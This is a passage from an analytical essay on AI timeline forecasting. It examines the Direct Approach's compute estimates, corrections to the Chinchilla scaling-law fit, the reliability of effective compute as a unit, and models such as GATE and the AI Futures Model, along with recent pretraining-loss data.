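The answer is extremely sensitive to the two guesses, because the formula implies

$$\text{compute} \propto \left(\frac{\text{length}}{\text{slowdown}}\right)^{1/\alpha + 1/\beta}$$

and the exponent is about 6.5. A tenfold longer text therefore takes about three million times as much compute. The guesses for length run from 3,129 tokens at the 15th percentile to 141,714 at the 85th, which alone spreads the requirement over more than ten orders of magnitude. With the slowdown's range included, the middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 10²⁶ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but theirs is no narrower.

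That range is from before Epoch made one adjustment. Training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP hadn't produced transformative AI by 2023, so Epoch lowered the probability that the requirement is below that level and, by less, the probability that it is just above it.

### An upper bound and its dates

Barnett and Besiroglu present the figure as a soft upper bound. A model that imitates experts almost perfectly should be able to do their work, but training a model to do that work without imitating them so closely may take less compute. Their example is Go, where a program can play very well in a style clearly unlike a person's.

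Epoch AI turned the bound into a forecast by taking each value in the distribution and multiplying its distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. The factor of 5/7 is a judgement, and it lowers the central figure about 600-fold, from 6 × 10³⁴ to about 10³² FLOP. Epoch thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models like those of 2023 remained the main approach.

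The forecast date for transformative AI has moved earlier. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, reported a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. In May 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reported a median of 2033. Epoch's page now gives a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch raised its assumptions about spending and algorithmic progress in October 2023, so at least part of the change came from a larger projected supply of compute. Epoch also says that these outputs illustrate what extrapolation predicts and aren't its authors' overall view.

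Hadshar's comparison shows how much supply matters. When she replaced Epoch's growth rates with those of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), the median moved from 2036 to 2065. In 2022, the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by roughly 6% to 11% a year. Spending has grown about 160% a year, so the later date came from a badly wrong input.

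### The correction to the Chinchilla fit

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the formula's published values didn't fit the experiments behind it. The team didn't have the experimental data, so they recovered data on 240 training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot.

One fault was that the paper rounded *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values. It averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller result met the stopping condition too early. One of the original authors confirmed this.

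The published formula implied that a model like Chinchilla should have about 70 training tokens per parameter. This was a warning sign, because Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, which agreed with their other two methods. The corrected formula also gives about 20.

The table shows the results of applying several fits to the central case of 21,000 tokens and a slowdown of 53. The last fit comes from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which refitted 217 of the runs.

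| Fit | *E* | *α* | *β* | Requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 6 × 10³⁴ |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 3 × 10³² |
| The same, with five outliers added | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 10³¹ |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.91 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 7 × 10³⁰ |

The correction lowers the requirement about 200-fold, and adding five unusual runs lowers it another 20-fold. All four fits describe the same set of experiments, but the requirements they imply differ by almost four orders of magnitude.

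Convergence Analysis reran Epoch's original program with the corrected values. The median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. The date moved by ten years because the program assumed that effective compute would grow fairly slowly. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a 200-fold reduction in the requirement brings the date forward by only about two years. The program's requirements and dates don't exactly match the other figures because it draws its inputs from wide ranges and uses different assumptions from the online forecast.

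Epoch AI acknowledged that results based on the old fit, including some of its own, might need revising. Its online forecast still lists the old exponents.

### Does the law hold that far out?

Hoffmann and colleagues' models had at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. Even a run at both limits would have taken 5 × 10²² FLOP, so the corrected requirement of 3 × 10³² FLOP extends the formula to at least six billion times the compute of any of their runs.

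Scaling-law extrapolations much shorter than the Direct Approach's are already unreliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four real sets of training runs and looked for other scaling-law parameters that fit each set at least as well as the standard method's. At 300 times the largest training compute in each set, the resulting estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

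The value of *E* is a more basic problem, because the derivation treats it as the true unpredictability of human text when it is only the level at which a fitted curve flattens out. A model that can refer back to only a limited stretch of text might level off slightly above the true figure. If the gap were just 0.01 nats, a judge with a slowdown of 53 would identify even an infinitely large model after about 9,300 tokens, so no amount of compute would get a model to 21,000 tokens. Nobody knows the entropy of human writing to within 0.01 nats, and the correction alone moved *E* by 0.12.

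Training data could also run out. The corrected central case needs 2.3 × 10¹⁶ training tokens, about 1,500 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Reusing text or generating more with AI may help, but the formula doesn't cover either option.

The formula was also fitted on web text, while the forecast concerns scientific papers. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) points out that scaling laws apply only to the kind of text they were fitted on. Results can differ even between two collections of web text. For one compute budget, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a best model size of 40 billion parameters with one collection and 73 billion with another, though the fitting methods also differed.

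Some of the original findings have held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three different ways of counting the models' parameters. This supports using the law to plan a somewhat larger training run, which is much easier than extending the law by ten orders of magnitude.

### Does indistinguishable text imply competence?

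The premise is most convincing when the judge is very good. A scientist who can check the calculations and repeat the experiments will eventually catch a model that only sounds scientific, while a judge who misses nearly all the clues may accept a well-written paper with invented data. But the compute estimate assumes a poor judge, which lowers the requirement and weakens the reason for thinking that a model which meets it can do science. With the corrected formula, replacing the slowdown of 53 with an ideal judge raises the requirement from 3 × 10³² to about 10⁴² FLOP.

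In experiments with Turing's game, models passed for people in five-minute conversations with ordinary judges but still couldn't do most people's jobs. Barnett and Besiroglu ask for expert judges and much longer texts, which is a far better test. It is still unclear how long the texts need to be. A paper may take a year of work, much of which never appears in it, so a model might also have to produce convincing laboratory notes and failed drafts. When Convergence Analysis raised the required length tenfold, the median date moved from 2033 to 2057.

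*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) praises the approach but questions whether human judges are slower than an ideal judge by a constant factor. A judge who knew she was too cautious could update faster, and people also misread which way evidence points. The review also mentions models that are nearly perfect except for rare, obvious mistakes, like the badly drawn hands in early AI pictures.

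Such mistakes can make the method too optimistic. Suppose a model writes exactly like an expert except that one token in a thousand is a blunder no expert would make. Its removable loss is only 0.001 nats, so with a slowdown of 53 the formula predicts that it will pass for an expert for about 93,000 tokens. But anyone who recognises the blunder will catch the model after about 1,000. Rare mistakes barely raise the loss, but they can matter a lot in real work, where one wrong step may ruin a long project.

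A model that writes text indistinguishable from web text would also show only the competence of people who write on the web. To match a leading scientist, the model has to imitate leading scientists in particular, and there is much less of their writing to learn from.

### Does competence require imitation?

Barnett and Besiroglu never claimed that a model must write indistinguishably from a human to do human-level work, and the systems of 2026 show that it doesn't have to, at least in mathematics. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that succeed, whether or not a mathematician would have written them that way.

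Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can even make a model a worse imitator. In the Kempner Institute's *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, it worsened a measure of imitation that reaches its minimum only when a model's outputs have the same distribution as the real text. A model can therefore get better at a task while moving away from the threshold that Barnett and Besiroglu use to recognise competence.

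The AI system behind OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*, probably took less training compute than the Direct Approach would have required. OpenAI hasn't said how much it used, but even a secret run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the largest known, would amount to about 4 × 10²⁹ in 2022 terms if methods improved threefold a year. That is less than every requirement in the table. (If they improved tenfold a year, it would be 5 × 10³¹, which is above the two lowest.)

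Results like this are consistent with an upper bound, because a bound allows for methods that need less compute. They don't show that imitation would have worked at the stated compute, so the doubts about the formula remain. But they make the bound less useful for forecasting. Epoch's 5/7 adjustment was a guess at how much less compute other methods would need, and reinforcement learning seems to have made the difference large in some fields and small in others.

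The Direct Approach predicts loss as an intermediate step, which also adds error. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that predicting benchmark scores directly from training compute worked better than predicting loss first and then scores from loss, because errors in the two steps compound.

The Direct Approach may still be a reasonable guide to the compute needed for work that nobody can score automatically, such as choosing a research question or judging a philosophical argument. Models have improved less at this work, and human examples remain one of the main things they can learn from. The compute required could be much closer to the bound than it is for mathematics.

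## Whether today's forecasts can rely on effective compute

Two forecasting models from 2025, Epoch AI's GATE and the AI Futures Model, still express the requirement for full automation as an amount of effective compute. GATE bases that amount on biological anchors, while the AI Futures Model bases it on AI's recent progress at programming. Effective compute is a usable unit over a year or two but becomes unreliable over longer periods, because a better method can save far more compute in a large training run than in a small one. It also misses much of what reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add to a model's abilities.

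### Where the two models get their requirements

GATE is an economic model of automation in which AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks as the effective compute of the largest training run grows, until it can do all of them. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, GATE and Davidson's model both set the effective compute required for full automation by the same method as Cotra's anchors. With its median settings, GATE reaches human-level AI in 2034.

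GATE therefore still relies on the anchors, and any errors in them carry over to the date it forecasts. It mostly adds economics. For example, it calculates how much investors would spend on AI, given what automation would earn them. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports an early result that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time. Epoch AI also built optional add-ons for investors' uncertainty and for workers who can't easily change jobs. These affect how quickly the economy reaches the compute requirement but don't change the requirement itself.

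The AI Futures Project thought that by 2025 benchmark results had become better evidence of how much compute human-level AI needs than comparisons with the brain. Its model first forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a leading AI company's whole programming staff. The model starts from METR's trend in coding time horizons. The forecaster guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, then uses the growth of effective compute to convert that horizon into an amount of effective compute. Later milestones include AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, but the group calls its translation from AI research to general ability very rough.

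The required horizon is hard to guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asked whether a horizon of one month at an 80% success rate would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. The two differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings, which would take nearly three and a half years at one doubling every four months.

It matters even more whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. The group expects this, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the setting for this effect could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This is one of 33 settings in the AI Futures Model, while METR's own model has eight.

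The group changed its requirement twice in the next eight months.

| Version | Basis of the requirement | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80% time horizon of 3 years | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | 80% time horizon of 1 year | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Time horizon, coding uplift and revenue | November 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that Kokotajlo cut the requirement to one year because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimate of four months per doubling. Much of the remaining change came from lowering that estimate from 5.5 months to four.

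In August the group added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple version in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, which gives

$$\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 4.2 \text{ doublings} \qquad 4.2 \times 5 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

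and a date of May 2028, without any figure for compute. The full model uses uplift to set the effective compute requirement instead. Time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. The agreement is only mild support, since all three reflect the same few years of rapid progress.

The latest version is from November 2026. METR had just reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They had put the chance of that at less than 4% even in their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier. They now expect AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance of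 AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Effective compute matters less in this model than in Cotra's. Suppose the time horizon has to double 12 more times and doubles every four months, so the Automated Coder is four years away. The effective compute required is then four orders of magnitude above current models if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or 2.8 if it grows fivefold. The date is the same either way, because the model uses the same growth rate to set the requirement and to work out when training runs will reach it. An error in that rate affects the date only if growth changes, for instance because chips run short or AI speeds up research.

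### Gains that depend on scale

The usual formula for effective compute multiplies training compute by *g*ᵗ, so it assumes that *t* years of better methods help every training run by the same factor. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They measured how much more compute an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, needed to reach the same loss as a modern transformer.

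The yearly rates for the two smaller runs in the table were calculated by spreading the gain over about twelve years, the period implied by the published rate for 10²³ FLOP.

| Training compute of the transformer (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3 times | 1.2 |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 26 times | 1.3 |
| 10²³ (extrapolated) | Over 20,000 times | 2.2 |

The same inventions therefore produce slow or fast progress depending on the size of the training run. Most of the 20,000-fold gain came from two changes, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against its data. Many smaller innovations added little to it.

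Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore come from larger training runs. Between the two measured rows, compute rises 30-fold and the gain rises about fourfold. If that pattern continued, compute growing fivefold a year would roughly double the gain every year, even with no new algorithms. In that case, a forecaster who expects spending on training to level off should expect slower algorithmic progress too. Cotra's model limited both spending and algorithmic progress but treated them as separate trends.

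The evidence for this is thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the bottom row is an extrapolation of the pattern by six orders of magnitude. They also left out improvements made after pretraining and relied on earlier research for their estimate of the gains from better data.

Estimates that compare finished models have different problems. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute by the estimates Epoch AI used. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. That figure is not credible, but the same method produced some of the more plausible estimates. Economist Parker Whitfill has argued that a more careful statistical model can also be badly wrong if it assumes that every lab's methods are equally good at any given time.

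In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) replied to a related argument about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve its own methods faster and faster without more chips. Such an explosion looks less likely if past methods improved mainly because training runs grew. Davidson agrees, but thinks the effect is small because of how companies probably measure progress.

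He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. The company could also train a smaller model with its 2026 methods, using only 10²⁵ FLOP, and find that 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that one. The two comparisons give

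$$\frac{10^{26}}{3 \times 10^{25}} \approx 3.3 \qquad \frac{2.5 \times 10^{25}}{10^{25}} = 2.5$$

The smaller number is the gain from new methods at fixed compute. The two numbers are close because training runs grow only a few-fold a year. Davidson thinks companies compare methods every few months, which would bring the numbers even closer.

That is a good answer for a company tracking its own progress, but it helps less with a requirement stated in 2020 terms, because differences in the yearly rate compound. Over six years, gains of 3.3 times a year multiply to about 1,400, while gains of 2.5 times a year multiply to about 240. Even the larger total doesn't show what the methods of 2020 would do with a trillion times the compute of their day, since nobody can run that experiment. Davidson wants companies to publish both comparisons, which would at least replace his invented numbers.

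### Better data or better models?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models to find out how much of the gain comes from better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. They then trained combinations of the two, such as a 2019 model on 2025 data. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest collection was about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was a far larger scrape of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will help a model learn.

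They couldn't compare losses fairly because the models had learned from different text. Instead they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, six years of better data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and six years of better recipes the same effect as 3.7 times more. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total:

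$$12.0 \times 3.7 \approx 44 \qquad 44^{1/6} \approx 1.9 \text{ per year}$$

This is well below the threefold yearly gain that forecasters often use, which would compound to about 730-fold over six years. The budget was 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's, so scale may explain much of the difference. Patel and Han also used only public recipes and data, and the leading labs probably have better ones.

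The split between data and recipes may not hold for large models either. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little room for useless text. Better recipes also made very large runs possible, a benefit their experiment couldn't measure. Without those improvements, training at that scale might break down or take far too long. The experiment also starts in 2019, two years after the invention of the transformer, so it leaves out the change that mattered most in Gundlach's comparison.

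The source of the gains affects how long they can last. People aren't writing enough new text to match the existing internet, and filtering a fixed collection of text can improve it only so much. Text written by AI may get around these limits, but Patel and Han didn't test it. But AI systems doing research could be good at testing different mixtures of data, so this kind of progress might speed up. Extending the 2019 to 2025 rate of progress into the future assumes that these effects cancel out.

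Another difficulty is that distillation from a larger model can raise the measured rate of progress without bringing human-level AI much closer. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. That looks like a more than 30-fold gain in methods, although copying a model doesn't produce one better than any that exists.

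### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI companies track perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss. Pachocki gave this loss for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

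*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend make the later decline four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

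The growth in effective compute implied by these falls in loss depends on how much of the loss better training could still remove. The next table uses the exponents from the corrected Chinchilla formula and two invented values for the removable loss.

| Removable loss at the start of the year | Effective compute growth for a fall of 0.022 | Growth for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 62 times |
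| 0.6 | 1.2 times | 5 times |

The recent fall could mean that effective compute is growing fivefold a year or more than sixtyfold, depending on the removable loss for OpenAI's code, which outsiders don't know. For the earlier period, the removable losses behind both estimates give much slower growth than the roughly tenfold a year that forecasters had measured across the industry. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, although it came out nearly three years later.

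One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud in similar terms, and it appeared in about March 2026, close to the break. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which leaves time for another large training run, since outsiders think the biggest ones usually take three or four months. If gw is right, the steep part of the line partly reflects a backlog of research and won't last.

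Anthropic's data, published on 4 December, fit this explanation fairly well. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that this difference may arise partly because OpenAI's loss had been nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

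The break could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. With GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. That affects the loss per token, but the change came too early to easily explain a break in 2026. Newer models may also do better on code simply because they train on more of it.

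Mowshowitz thinks the data should increase confidence that AI progress is speeding up. Some real acceleration seems likely, since Anthropic's curve steepened too. But the simplest explanation for such a sharp break at OpenAI is a failure followed by a recovery.

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has a matching break, though one might be expected if pretraining improved so suddenly. In a note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Models can write as much as they need on both indices, so one that reasons better at length can score higher with almost the same loss.

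METR hypothesizes that OpenAI's scores rose before 2026 mainly because its models got better at using more tokens, and that pretraining contributed more afterwards. The total improvement could then have been steady even though its sources changed. METR proposed this in a note that had less review than its reports. It could test the hypothesis by giving old and new models the same limited number of tokens. If the hypothesis is right, the scores should then show a break in 2026.

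### Equal loss, unequal ability

Loss measures the results of pretraining, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve, says loss is an excellent research tool and helps to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Techkoll reports from the same article that large-scale reinforcement learning gave Anthropic's models big gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index with almost no change in loss. Two models can therefore predict text about equally well and still differ widely in what they can do, because one has been trained much more on completing tasks.

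This effect is easier to estimate for open-weight models, because anyone can measure their loss on the same text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured it for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores on the index rose by 6.9 points for each year of later release (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress didn't depend on lower loss. The result was similar whether loss was measured on code, web text or other writing, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's break only reflects more training on code.

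Ivanov doesn't know whether this holds for the leading closed models, and the case of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggests that the share can be well over half. An effective compute figure calculated from loss would leave out all of this progress.

Effective compute also leaves out gains from test-time compute, because it describes only training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on hard science and mathematics questions as they would have from ten times more training compute.

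That exchange rate doesn't hold for every task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures of ability. On three of them, mostly about programming and mathematics, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. There was no acceleration on the fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. A year of reinforcement learning could therefore count as a large increase in effective compute on one test and a very small one on another.

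This also affects how to interpret the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models, the main evidence behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. He asks why the later speed-up shouldn't be the same effect of reinforcement learning. If it is, AI is speeding up research less than METR guessed, and those forecasts are probably too early.

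Growth from this source may also slow. Kokotajlo pointed out in 2025 that companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of a model's training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

### Rules for using the unit

Forecasters can avoid the worst of these errors in a few ways:

1. Measure the distance to human-level AI from a recent model, as Crox and the AI Futures Project do, not from the methods of 2020.
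2. State the size of training run at which anyone measured the rate of algorithmic progress, and lower the rate if training runs stop growing.
3. Leave out gains from distillation when the target is better than any existing model.
4. Track reinforcement learning separately from pretraining, and don't rely on loss to measure it.
5. Say how much compute the finished system may use while it works. The AI Futures Model does this by letting Automated Coders use 5% of a company's compute.

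A forecaster should also try several rates of algorithmic progress, since Epoch AI's 80% interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year. If the forecast date moves by many years across these rates, the forecast depends on an unknown rate of progress.

The best reason to keep using effective compute is that counting only physical compute is worse. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that methods improved two- to fivefold a year. A forecaster who ignored that gain would repeat Cotra's main mistake in a more extreme form.

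The alternatives to effective compute aren't much easier to measure. Time horizons become more expensive to test as tasks get longer. For coding uplift, an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4x, while a METR study of programmers found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low. A company can at least estimate effective compute directly, by training small models with its old and new methods.

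At the growth rates of recent years, a tenfold error in effective compute also moves the forecast date by only about a year.
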